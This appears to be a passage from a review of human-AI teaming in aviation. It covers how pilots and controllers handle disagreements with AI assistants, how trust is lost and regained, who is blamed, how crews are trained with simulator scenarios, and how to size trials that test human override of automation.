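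An experiment with military pilots is relevant to whether such a system should ask before taking over. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four computer tasks at once while a program estimated their workload. In some sessions the automation took over a task by itself, and in others the aviator chose whether to hand it over. The display either showed what the automation was doing and why, or did not.

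Aviators who chose the handoff kept a better understanding of the situation during it than those who were forced into it. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching a task it was already doing. The display that gave reasons increased workload, much as the richer displays in the ARTIMATION study slowed controllers' decisions. Voluntary handoffs without explanations gave the best overall results, and forced handoffs with explanations gave the worst. The sample was small and the tasks were much simpler than air traffic control, but choice had large effects on understanding and trust.

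When the machine asks whether it should take over a task, an overloaded controller has to divert attention to the offer. Controllers could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand which tasks the machine may take and at what load. For instance, a controller might allow it to handle routine radio frequency changes whenever he has more than 15 aircraft. He would still have chosen to hand over the task, but he would have made that choice at a quiet time.

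The machine also needs a rule for giving tasks back. If it took over a task when the sector had 16 aircraft and returned it at 15, the task could change hands every few minutes as a single flight entered or left. Returning it only when traffic falls to 12 would prevent this. The controller taking the task back must also learn what happened in the meantime. When controllers change shifts, the one leaving briefs the one arriving, and the machine could do the same by listing each aircraft it dealt with and anything still unfinished. It should keep the task until the controller accepts it, so that the task isn't dropped while the controller thinks the machine is still doing it.

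## Trust, rank and cohesion after a disagreement

After a disagreement, the crew still has to work with the AI system and with each other for the rest of the flight. How they treat its next objection depends partly on how the last one turned out or seemed to turn out.

### What each outcome teaches

The machine can be right or wrong and the person can yield or resist, so a disagreement has four possible outcomes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives names for the two bad ones: "misuse" is accepting incorrect advice, and "disuse" is rejecting correct advice. In the wet-runway case, the outcomes look like this to the crew:

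| | The captain goes around | The captain lands |
|---|---|---|
| The landing was unsafe | The crew avoids a possible overrun but never sees it | Disuse. The aircraft may overrun, but if it stops in time the machine seems to have been wrong |
| The landing was safe | Misuse. The crew loses time and fuel, and can't tell that the go-around was needless | The landing confirms the captain's judgement |

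After a go-around, the crew cannot tell whether it prevented an overrun or was unnecessary. Landing does provide evidence, but it is misleading because most unsafe landings end without an accident. Suppose the assistant objects to 100 landings, of which 50 are unsafe, and one in ten of the unsafe landings ends in an overrun. If the captains land every time, five aircraft overrun and 95 stop on the runway. To the crews, the assistant would seem to be right 5 per cent of the time, although half of its objections were correct.

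Crews could therefore learn from experience alone to ignore an assistant that deserves their attention. The airline can correct this by calculating afterwards how much runway each disputed landing needed. If the crew went around and landed on the same runway ten minutes later, the deceleration on that landing gives a fair estimate of the tyre grip that the assistant had to assume.

Controllers sometimes get better feedback. A controller who sends the disputed climb clearance and then leaves both aircraft alone can see on radar how close they pass. But if he turns one of them as a precaution, he can't tell whether the conflict was real.

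In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people compared images of faces, and an AI gave advice only when it disagreed with their answer. They changed their answer 59 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 16 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Users of a different decision aid, in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, were much less selective, following 75 per cent of its correct advice and 68 per cent of its wrong advice. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an airline could use a simulator to measure how often its pilots accept correct and incorrect challenges from an AI.

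### Losing trust and regaining it

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a review of aerospace research, warns that people often assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. It cites one pilot's prediction that a single error by an automatic ground collision avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off. No published experiment seems to have tested how pilots or controllers regain trust after a machine has wrongly objected, so the evidence on repairing trust comes from studies of robots and cars.

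*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot that delivered construction materials. Average trust was 65.3 before they worked with it, 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. The robot then apologised and showed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. After a failure in a second task, the apology and sad face recovered 38 per cent.

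Some of that recovery might have come without an apology. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an automated driving experiment with groups of 20 people, trust fell after the first failure. It was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and continued to rise while the system worked normally. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists promises and explanations among the other methods researchers have tried, and notes that they can work if the timing is right.

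These results describe how people felt, which is only loosely related to what they do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variance in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20). A pilot could say he trusts the assistant again and still reject its next warning.

Regaining trust is also the wrong goal while the machine still has the fault. If an apology restores a pilot's confidence but nobody has corrected the fault, he is more likely to accept the same error next time. After a wrong objection, the crew needs to know what fault caused it, which situations the fault affects and whether anyone has fixed it. For example, the airline might explain that the assistant had used a wind report eight minutes old, and that pilots should check the time of the report until the software is updated. An engineer should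 base this explanation on the recorded data, because a language model's own account of its reasons may be wrong.

How far trust should fall after a wrong challenge depends on how many challenges have been recorded. A pilot who has received one correct challenge and then one wrong one has seen the system's success rate drop from 100 to 50 per cent. But if 160 of 200 challenges across the airline's fleet were correct, one more error lowers the rate only from 80 to 79.6 per cent. Serious challenges may be as rare as TCAS resolution advisories, so a pilot's own experience is a poor guide. Airlines would need to share the fleet's record, broken down by type of situation.

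In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told a target-recognition system's false-alarm rate in advance trusted the system more than people who were not. They trusted it no less when the rate was high than when it was low, which may have been reasonable because the system's overall reliability was the same in both cases. Asking pilots a general question about trust may therefore not show whether they have understood how often an alarm is false.

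### How controllers learn a tool's weak points

Controllers already do some of this informally. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers in two UK operations rooms, observed trainees in simulators, and held long discussions with 12 controllers and with college instructors. The study is part of a project to develop AI agents for air traffic control, but the controllers used existing tools, including software that warns of possible conflicts.

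UK controllers work in a "watch", a group that shares shifts and runs a set of neighbouring sectors. Before an aircraft crosses from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree its heading and height. If one of them then hands it over at a different heading or height, colleagues consider them a bad controller. Controllers therefore come to trust each other by seeing each other keep many small agreements.

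Trust in the tools develops more unevenly. One controller said at least half of the possible conflicts a tool showed for a planned climb were never conflicts, and that controllers had to become good at weeding these out. Another considered a tool right 90 per cent of the time but watched it more carefully in situations where it had misled him before. Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern "trust contours", since a controller may trust a tool fully in one situation and hardly at all in another. They argue that AI tools could be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can learn when to trust them.

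Controllers also observe how colleagues use the tools and swap tips, so a new controller doesn't have to discover every weakness alone. The study is small and gives no figures on whether the controllers' judgements were accurate. Watches differed in how they used the same equipment, and a watch could also pass on bad habits, such as dismissing a kind of warning that is sometimes right. Supervisors could check for this by comparing the warnings each watch ignores with what the aircraft later did.

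Pilots at large airlines often fly with someone they have rarely or never met, so they have fewer chances to learn this way and would depend more on the airline to tell them where the assistant is weak. An update to a learned system could also change its weak points overnight, while pilots and controllers still relied on what they knew of the old version. The developer would therefore have to explain how the system's behaviour had changed, using situations that crews recognise.

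### A teammate without rank

An AI system has no rank, but people may still treat it as an expert. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a problem that they could solve only by combining information held by different members. Some teams included a member based on ChatGPT. When the AI had all the relevant information, its teams trusted it and made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. When the AI had only part of the information, as the humans did, its teams mistrusted it and did no better than all-human teams. A cockpit assistant is more like the AI with partial information, because it has current wind data but can't see the thunderstorm that the captain is looking at.

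The closest evidence on speaking up comes from intensive care. In *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) recorded 45 four-person teams of doctors and nurses treating a simulated patient. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adapts its breathing support to the patient. It does not talk, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months. The researchers noted each time someone took information from the ventilator or from a colleague, and what the team did next. They defined speaking up as contradicting what the other team members were saying or doing.

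In the better-performing half of the teams, people spoke up immediately after consulting the ventilator much more often than chance would predict (*z* = 5.09; values beyond ±1.96 are statistically significant), while in the other half the link was weak and not significant (*z* = 0.87). After getting information from a colleague, people in the better teams spoke up less often than chance would predict (*z* = −2.06), and the other teams showed nearly the same pattern (*z* = −1.92). The better teams did not speak up more often overall than the others.

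Bienefeld and colleagues expected people to speak up more easily on behalf of a machine, because they risk less embarrassment if it is wrong. The results fit that idea but don't prove it. A ventilator reading may contain a new fact that contradicts the plan, while a question to a colleague often leads to more questions. The ventilator also never supported one person against another. Applying these findings to a cockpit requires inference, and three situations need separate treatment.

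In the first case, the first officer doubts the landing and the assistant then advises a go-around. The intensive-care results suggest that the first officer will find it easier to object. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the length of lines gave in to a wrong majority about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. No one has tested whether a machine's support has the same effect on a first officer facing a captain.

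When the first officer and the assistant both object to a landing, the captain also has to work out whether the first officer is objecting independently or repeating the assistant's warning. Suppose 5 per cent of landing decisions in these conditions are wrong. The first officer objects to 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the sound ones, while the assistant objects to 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If the assistant objects, the chance that the captain is wrong is 32 per cent. If the first officer independently objects too, it rises to 85 per cent, but if the first officer is only repeating the assistant's warning, it stays at 32 per cent. The first officer should therefore say where the doubt comes from, as in "I thought so too, the runway looks flooded".

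A captain may lose some standing after an AI system corrects them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some cases missed an invalid course. Either the adviser or an AI corrected the error, so every final schedule was valid. Participants still put less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, and they did not trust the AI more for catching it. They met the adviser only once and often could not check the advice themselves. A first officer who has watched the captain make good decisions all day has more evidence of the captain's judgment, so the loss of trust would probably be smaller.

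The second situation is a warning that contradicts both pilots. Their agreement may carry little weight, because in the wet-runway case both relied on the same old wind report, but it can still feel like two against one. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), some groups worked with an unhelpful AI assistant. Groups whose assistant had a robotic voice found it easier to treat as an outsider and became more cohesive, while cohesion was low in groups whose assistant sounded human. The researchers inferred this indirectly, from pronouns such as "we", and these groups were right to exclude the assistant. A crew could unite in the same way against an assistant that is correct, and feel like a better team as a result. One protection is for the monitoring pilot to read the current wind aloud before either pilot says whether the warning is right.

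In the third situation, the first officer has a doubt but says nothing, expecting the machine to speak if there is a real problem. The experiments on automation bias, in which people missed failures that the automation did not announce, make this plausible. But there is also evidence against it. In one of four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 602 people judged a bank employee's responsibility for a harmful loan decision. On a 100-point scale, they rated it about 14 points higher when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was another human. If first officers also feel more responsible beside a machine, they may speak up more. However, the employee had only the AI as a partner, while a first officer also has a captain who can take responsibility.

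The silence would let more errors through even with a very good machine. Suppose the machine detects 95 per cent of the captain's errors, and the first officer independently speaks up about half of them. Together they miss 25 errors in 1,000. If the first officer stops speaking up, the machine alone misses 50, and nobody would raise problems it cannot detect, such as the captain becoming ill. Airlines could keep the first officer's required calls in place, and designers could have the machine wait a few seconds, when there is time, so that the first officer speaks first.

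### Effects on the human team

A machine that spots errors well could still do harm if it made people work together less well. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, tested this with 54 people with an average age of 23. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with each member controlling one part of its movement. Ten teams were all human. In the other 12, two people worked with "Alice", introduced as an advanced AI but secretly controlled by an experimenter who was an expert at the task.

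The teams with Alice passed fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though they included an expert. The difference was negligible for easy rings and significant for intermediate and hard ones. People working with Alice pressed their controls more often, spoke less, blinked more and had wider pupils, which the researchers interpret as signs of stress and a higher mental load. Their trust in Alice rose over three sessions, but their performance did not catch up with that of the all-human teams, which were significantly ahead in the second and third sessions, though not in the first.

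Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the presence of an AI. Their design can't establish that, because no team worked with the same expert introduced as a human. They also ran the all-human teams in an earlier phase than the Alice teams, and the expert used an ordinary monitor while everyone else wore a headset. The experts' style of flying could have been harder to follow than a fellow beginner's. The reduced conversation can't fully explain the result either, since the all-human teams also did better in trials where nobody was allowed to talk.

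A 2026 experiment used a real language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality. Sixteen teams of two undergraduates and the AI, and 17 teams of three undergraduates, spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text. The AI wrote the most but contributed the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other and reported a lower sense of belonging and status than those in all-human teams. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. Part of the effect may come from having one human partner instead of two, but the link with how much the AI wrote suggests that designers could reduce the harm by making it say less.

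Flathmann and colleagues (2023) varied how much control an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources. People's performance improved when the AI's influence shrank over time, but stopped improving when it grew. If the same applies in a cockpit, a first officer might become less able to question an assistant that gradually takes over more of their checks.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, found little harm. Participants contributed to a common pool in groups that they believed were either all human or included an AI. Their ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly, although those with an AI felt slightly less pressure to do what the group expected. Group members saw only anonymous totals, so the AI could not dominate a discussion. In both studies that found weaker teamwork, the supposed AI talked more than its human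 teammates. How much an assistant talks may therefore matter more than whether it is a machine, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

Student teams may be a poor guide to airline crews. The students are strangers without ranks or agreed procedures, and they can stop talking if they feel awkward. A pilot monitoring has to call out speeds, heights and deviations regardless of mood, so some communication should continue after a disagreement. Students also face no danger, and Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that a laboratory cannot realistically or ethically create the sense of danger found in high-stakes work. Danger could make a crew cooperate more closely, or it could make them less patient with a machine that interrupts.

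But professionals have more at stake. An undergraduate whom an AI ignores for an 18-minute session loses nothing when it ends, while a first officer whose checks the machine duplicates on every flight may start to wonder what the job is for. The intensive-care teams were professionals who had used their ventilator for nearly three years on average, and in the better teams it seemed to help people speak. That is encouraging, but the ventilator was silent, and an assistant that comments on colleagues' decisions is much harder to accept.

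### Who gets the blame

A pilot who crashes after rejecting an AI's advice will be asked why, and so will a pilot who accepts bad advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), Kirwan, a safety specialist at EUROCONTROL, calls this a "double bind" because it is easy to blame the human in both cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, Franchina (2023) raises the unsettled legal questions of whether a controller has a duty to follow an AI's suggestion, whether rejecting a correct one is negligent, and whether a court could use the suggestion as evidence.

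An authority table would settle part of this in advance. If procedure requires the captain to go around unless he states a safety reason, he breaks a rule by landing without stating one. If the assistant only asks a question, a wrong answer from the captain is not a violation. Without a written rule, investigators would have to decide afterwards how much weight the captain should have given the assistant.

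Hindsight would bias that decision. In the earlier example, 95 of the machine's 1,094 objections were justified, so a crew that rejected every one would have been right 999 times. But only rejecting a justified objection could lead to the accident the machine predicted. An investigator who looked only at accidents would find that the machine had been right each time, and might conclude that the crew was reckless to doubt it. A fair reviewer has to ask how often such warnings had been right before, and whether the crew had time to check this one.

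European aviation already has a principle for such cases, called Just Culture. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the EU definition, which protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. A captain who checked the wind and wrongly judged the runway long enough would normally be protected, as would a controller who followed a wrong suggestion because he was trained to. A pilot who silenced every warning without reading it might not be protected.

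The reference to training makes the employer partly responsible. Baumgartner and Malakis, both controllers, wrote in 2023 that controllers received no formal training in machine learning and its limitations. They argue that it would be hard to blame untrained staff for decisions arising from machine learning. Franchina suggests that liability should depend on how independently the AI acts and how transparent it is. Where a person supervises the AI, or the AI is transparent, courts would keep the usual tests of what that person intended and caused. They would relax these tests where the AI acts on its own or nobody can see how it works. A cockpit assistant could be hard to classify, because the captain supervises it but cannot see how it estimated tyre grip.

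Fear of blame could change what people do long before any accident. Kirwan warns that pilots and controllers may agree with the AI whenever a situation is unclear, because agreeing is easier to defend. They may also report less honestly. If a pilot writes "I considered that the AI might be right, but preferred my own experience", the airline learns something useful, but a prosecutor could use the statement as evidence. EU Regulation 376/2014 limits how employers can use such reports against staff, but it does not override criminal law. Courts apply their own standards, and one convicted four Skyguide employees after the Überlingen collision.

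The airline therefore has to record disagreements carefully. It needs a log to learn how often the machine is right and how people respond. Each entry should contain the message, the data behind it, the software version, what the crew could see at the time, and what they did. The log must also include objections that turned out to be needless, because the airline can't calculate the machine's success rate without them. But if the log identified the captain in every dispute, it could easily be used for discipline, and captains would soon learn to give whichever reason sounded safest.

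Airlines already handle a similar problem with recorded flight data. Analysts commonly study the data without names, and only a few trusted people can identify and contact a crew. Disagreement logs could work the same way, with accident investigators able to see entries with names under the restrictions that apply to cockpit voice recordings. Pilots' and controllers' representatives should agree on these terms before the system enters service, because staff are unlikely to believe promises made after the first accident.

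The log can protect people as well as expose them. Kirwan expects that after an accident the AI's developer may claim that the human was in charge throughout, even if the AI strongly influenced the decision. A pilot could dispute that claim with the log, which would show the warning, how much time was left to judge it and which figures were missing from the display.

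## Training for disagreement and testing the team

A new system has no record of disagreements with crews, so crews have to first experience its objections in training. A sensible sequence is for them to learn the system's limits, rehearse short replies to its challenges, practise under time pressure, and then go over the results with an instructor. No airline or researcher appears to have tested the whole sequence. The evidence for its parts ranges from a controlled experiment to the opinions of training specialists.

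### Learning the machine's limits

A pilot who knows an assistant well can predict when it will object and when it will miss something. Pilots could gain this knowledge by reading about the assistant or by working with it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*. They recruited 60 students and staff at a university, nearly all regular video game players. Each person flew a simulated aircraft alongside another controlled by a rule-based program, and the pair had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons some of them carried. Twenty people first read a six-page description of the program, twenty flew a practice round with it, and twenty did neither.

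Preparation changed how people used the program. Its aircraft could survive more damage than theirs, and both prepared groups gave it more of the dangerous work from the start. The unprepared group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. But average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for those who had read about the program, 1,295 for those who had practised with it and 1,275 for the unprepared group. On a three-question quiz about the program's behaviour, the prepared groups averaged about 1.85 and the unprepared group 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

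The two methods had different drawbacks. People who read the document tended to hand all the dangerous work to the program, which protected their own aircraft but meant they usually missed the bonus for finishing early. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could apply it. People who had practised with the program experimented more with its automatic mode, but they understood its inner workings less well and reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration, which is plausible, but no group received that combination. The program also obeyed commands without ever objecting.

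The interviews give more direct guidance on what to teach. Twenty-three participants valued knowing how the program chose its targets and routes, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most found its formulas too complicated to use. An airline's document could therefore be short, covering the data the assistant uses, the situations in which it has been wrong, and the faults that would keep it silent. An instructor could then describe a dozen approaches, ask pilots to predict whether the assistant would object to each, and use their wrong predictions to decide what they should practise.

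Teams could also cross-train, with members practising each other's jobs. A pilot could play the assistant, seeing only its data and deciding when to object to a colleague's approach. In a 2013 experiment with 36 people, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah found that people who swapped roles with a robot during training later worked with it more smoothly than people who had trained it by rating its actions. The robot also learned from the swap, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from what the people learned.

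### Agreements and short replies

Shively and colleagues propose extending crew resource management to automated teammates. Pilots would brief the machine before a flight, as they brief each other, on topics such as alternate airports and areas of concern. "Working agreements" would specify who does what and when the machine should speak up. For example, an agreement could allow the machine to propose a new route only when the saving passes a set threshold, so that it doesn't interrupt whenever the wind shifts. An authority table would supply much of the agreements' content.

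The proposal has no trial data, and it leaves open how to make sure that people listen to the machine. But Shively and colleagues give a useful history of earlier training. Early airline courses borrowed heavily from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Many pilots disliked them, and trainers could not easily measure changes in attitude or transfer them to the cockpit. Over about two decades, the emphasis moved to specific behaviours that an instructor can observe during a full simulated flight. A course that simply tells pilots to trust AI the right amount would repeat the early mistake of focusing on attitudes rather than behaviour.

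A short reply to a challenge is a behaviour that an instructor can observe. It tells the other pilot what the captain has decided, and it leaves a reason in the log. Crews already do this with "Unable, TCAS RA". Possible replies in the two invented cases are:

| Decision | Captain | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "Going around" | "Stopping the climb at three four zero" |
| Reject | "Landing, storm ahead" | "Climb stands, turning the other aircraft" |
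| Check | "Read me the wind, decide by a thousand feet" | "Checking the climb rate, one minute" |

The replies in the last row include a deadline because, without one, a crew can end up continuing by default while they check. The monitoring pilot should answer with the wind reading rather than "it looks fine", so that the captain can compare it with the assistant's figure. Crews can learn these replies in a classroom, where the instructor plays recorded challenges and the pilots answer within a few seconds. They then swap roles so that the first officer also practises disagreeing with a captain who has rejected a correct warning.

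Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026) say in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* that instructors should assess whether trainees clearly state disagreement with an AI's output, question its recommendations, say aloud how uncertain they are, and intervene in time. Their case study of Turkish Airlines draws on company documents and interviews. The airline's AI tools help with flight dispatch, crew rosters, maintenance and safety analysis, so none is a cockpit teammate.

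The interviews suggested that staff may hesitate to challenge an AI when they don't know who is accountable for the decision, especially in a hierarchical workplace. People in cultures that defer more to authority may also treat the tool's output as the wish of management, which could give the tool the company's authority. Sarikaya and colleagues do not report how many people they interviewed or measure whether training changed anyone's behaviour. Two of the three researchers work at the airline's training centre. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about what to assess, but it can't show that the training works.

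### Practising without warning

The best evidence for surprising pilots in training comes from TCAS. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots who had trained with unannounced RAs tended to react better to real ones. This association is based on pilots' own reports and may not be causal, because airlines that surprise their pilots may also train them better in other ways.

The survey also found that no type of RA featured in training more than 80 per cent of the time, and crossing RAs featured only about 30 per cent. A crossing RA is an instruction to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, which can seem like flying towards the danger. Pilots therefore get the least practice with an instruction they have strong reason to doubt. An airline could make the same mistake with an AI assistant if its pilots rehearse only challenges that look sensible from the cockpit.

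More training of the same kind may not be enough. About 5 per cent of the 3,800 respondents, or 190 pilots, had been involved in an unfollowed RA. Only about 5 per cent of those, or roughly ten pilots, had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. These figures do not show whether untrained pilots did worse, because that would require the same information about pilots who followed their RAs.

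Crews also need to practise keeping to their clearance after an early warning. In June 2016, an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737 came too close in Bulgarian upper airspace. The A320's crew departed from their clearance after a traffic advisory, without telling the controller, and then ignored the resolution advisory (RA) that followed. A training exercise that began with the RA would not have covered their first mistake.

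IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020) recommends simulator training in every type of resolution advisory (RA) and says instructors should be free to insert one at any point in a session. This is consistent with the survey, but neither organisation reports having compared unannounced RAs with announced ones in training.

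When crews train with an AI assistant, instructors also have to vary how much time they get to respond. Crews could first handle the wet-runway challenge with five minutes left, then with 70 seconds, and finally with 35 seconds while dealing with a radio call. If they started with the shortest time, they would have no chance to practise checking and would learn only to obey or refuse.

### A session with four unannounced events

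After this preparation, each crew flies several short flights in a simulator. The pilots know that the assistant may speak, but not when it will do so or whether it will be right. On some approaches nothing is wrong and the assistant correctly stays silent. The other approaches contain four events, in an order that changes from crew to crew:

| The assistant is | What happens | A sound response | What the instructor watches for |
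|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Seventy seconds before touchdown on a wet runway, it reports a 10-knot tailwind and recommends a go-around | The crew checks the wind and goes around | Whether the go-around starts by 500 feet, and whether the pilots fly it correctly |
| Wrong | It recommends a go-around because of an old wind report. The tower has just reported a headwind, and a thunderstorm has moved across the go-around path | The captain states the reason for continuing and lands | Who notices the age of the report, and whether the stated reason is the real one |
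| Silent | Its wind data stops updating, and the tailwind rises above the limit the crew agreed before the descent | The monitoring pilot calls out the limit and the crew goes around | Whether anyone reads the wind unprompted, and how soon after it passes the limit |
| Uncertain | Ten minutes before landing, it asks whether the runway is long enough, because two reports of braking conditions conflict | The crew asks for a newer report and agrees when to abandon the approach | Whether one pilot keeps flying while the other checks, and whether they set a deadline |

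When the assistant is right, the captain has to fly the go-around as well as say "Going around". Many of the poor responses to TCAS were manoeuvres in the right direction but too weak. The instructor should therefore record when the captain answers, when thrust increases and when the aircraft starts to climb.

The second event is fair only if the crew can find evidence of the error in time. Without the tower's wind report, pilots who went around would have followed procedure, and marking them down would teach them to distrust the assistant in general. The thunderstorm makes a needless go-around dangerous.

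The instructor should have the assistant stay silent about the tailwind only after several approaches on which it performed well, because the test works only once the crew has begun to rely on it. If nobody notices the tailwind, the instructor can let the landing continue, since an overrun in a simulator hurts no one. Afterwards, the instructor should ask each pilot separately whether they had a doubt and kept quiet, because a first officer who expected the assistant to give a warning may not admit it in front of the captain.

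The uncertain case has no single correct answer. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) recommend this kind of scenario in *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*. They want instructors to treat confusion as a condition they can observe and assess, not as a personal failure. A pilot who says early on, "I don't know why it's asking that," gives a colleague the chance to help. The recommendation is sensible, but they don't report testing it.

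Controllers could face the same four events in the climb-clearance case. The assistant correctly warns that a slow climb will bring the airliner too close to the crossing aircraft. In another run, it gives the same warning after the controller has turned the crossing aircraft by radio, because nobody has entered the turn in the system. It later loses track of an aircraft and gives no warning of a real conflict. Finally, it shows a wide range of possible climb rates and prompts the controller to check. The instructor watches whether the controller gives the other aircraft enough attention during each event.

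Because the session contains one correct recommendation and one wrong one, crews may leave believing that half the assistant's recommendations are wrong. If the true figure across the fleet is 20 per cent, the training will have made them too suspicious. The instructor should tell them the real figure and explain that the session includes so many failures because pilots would otherwise rarely encounter them.

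The debrief should begin before the pilots learn which challenges were right. Each pilot first writes down what they believed when the assistant spoke and what evidence they had, so that hindsight or the captain's opinion is less likely to change what they remember. They then watch a replay. For real RAs, IATA and EUROCONTROL suggest that the safety manager review an animation of the flight with both pilots and, if possible, a training captain, in a positive spirit. A simulator debrief can use the same format. If a crew rejected a correct warning and still stopped on the runway, the instructor should show how small a loss of braking would have made the aircraft overrun.

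### Two teams with the same acceptance rate

An airline that has trained its crews will want to know whether they now handle challenges well, and the share they accept is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose the assistant makes 100 challenges, of which 70 are right:

| Team | Right challenges accepted (of 70) | Wrong challenges accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
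| A | 65 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 56 | 24 | 80 | 62 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Teams A and B each receive 100 challenges from the machine, 70 right and 30 wrong, and each team accepts 80. Team A accepts 65 of the right challenges and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, so it makes 80 correct decisions. Team B accepts 56 of the right challenges and rejects only six of the wrong ones, so it makes 62. B accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong challenges, which means its choices are unrelated to whether the machine is right. It would make 70 correct decisions by accepting every challenge.

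Counting correct decisions can also be misleading, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Suppose accepting a wrong challenge does 1 unit of harm and rejecting a right one does *r* units. Team A's mistakes then do 5*r* + 15 units of harm, while accepting every challenge does 30, so team A does better than blind acceptance only when *r* is less than 3. If an overrun is 20 times as harmful as a needless go-around, team A's mistakes do 115 units of harm, compared with 30 for blind acceptance.

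That result supports the go-around rule in the authority table, but teams still need judgement. A team that accepts every challenge has no defence when a software update makes the machine worse, or when a wrong recommendation is dangerous. An assessor should therefore report, for each situation, how often the team accepts right challenges and how often it accepts wrong ones, along with the harm that each mistake could do. For team A these rates are 93 and 50 per cent. The assessor also needs the share of errors that the crew caught while the machine was silent, because counts of challenges leave these out.

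### How much a trial can prove

Suppose 60 crews each face one dangerous takeover in a simulator and all of them override it in time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

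After 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 20. It would take 299 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below one in 1,000.

Sixty crews means 120 airline pilots, so a developer may prefer to test fewer crews several times each. But a crew that succeeds once is more likely than average to succeed again, and its later trials add less information. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew. The value *ρ* measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Applied roughly to 60 trials without a failure, the correction gives these upper limits on the true failure rate:

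| Design | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crews, one trial each | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 crews, four trials each | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 crews, 12 trials each | 5% | 19% | 45% |

The developer cannot estimate *ρ* from a trial without failures, because every crew has the same perfect record, so the developer has to justify a value from other tests. Crews also become more alert after the first event, so each crew's response to its first unannounced event is the closest to how it would respond in service. The developer should report these first responses separately.

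Even a test with 60 independent crews would show only how pilots handle the takeover the testers chose. The same crews might fail if other alarms were sounding, as they were in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The developer has to repeat the test for each situation that could plausibly change the result, which quickly becomes expensive.

### Kirwan's questions for designers

A structured list can help a developer choose what to test. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from involving users in the design to preparing the organisation, though its counts for the separate areas add up to 167. Fifty-one of the requirements also appear in EASA's guidance. The largest area covers how people and the AI make sense of a situation together, and 18 requirements concern skills and training.

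Kirwan words the requirements as questions for the design team. Several bear directly on disagreement and override, and each suggests a test:

| Question for the design team | Possible test |
|---|---|
| When the AI controls the switching of tasks, can the human reject one? | Have it take over an unsuitable task, and time how long people need to refuse |
| If the AI hands back control unexpectedly, does the human have enough information to take over safely? | Shut it down without warning, then ask the user what it was doing |
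| If the two can negotiate, does the human make the final call? | Have it repeat a wrong recommendation after the user has rejected it |
| Can the AI detect poor decisions by the user and offer alternatives? | Give it recorded errors mixed with sound decisions, and count misses and false alarms |

The tests matter because a team could answer most of these questions correctly by pointing to a button, but only a trial can show whether a startled pilot finds that button in time.

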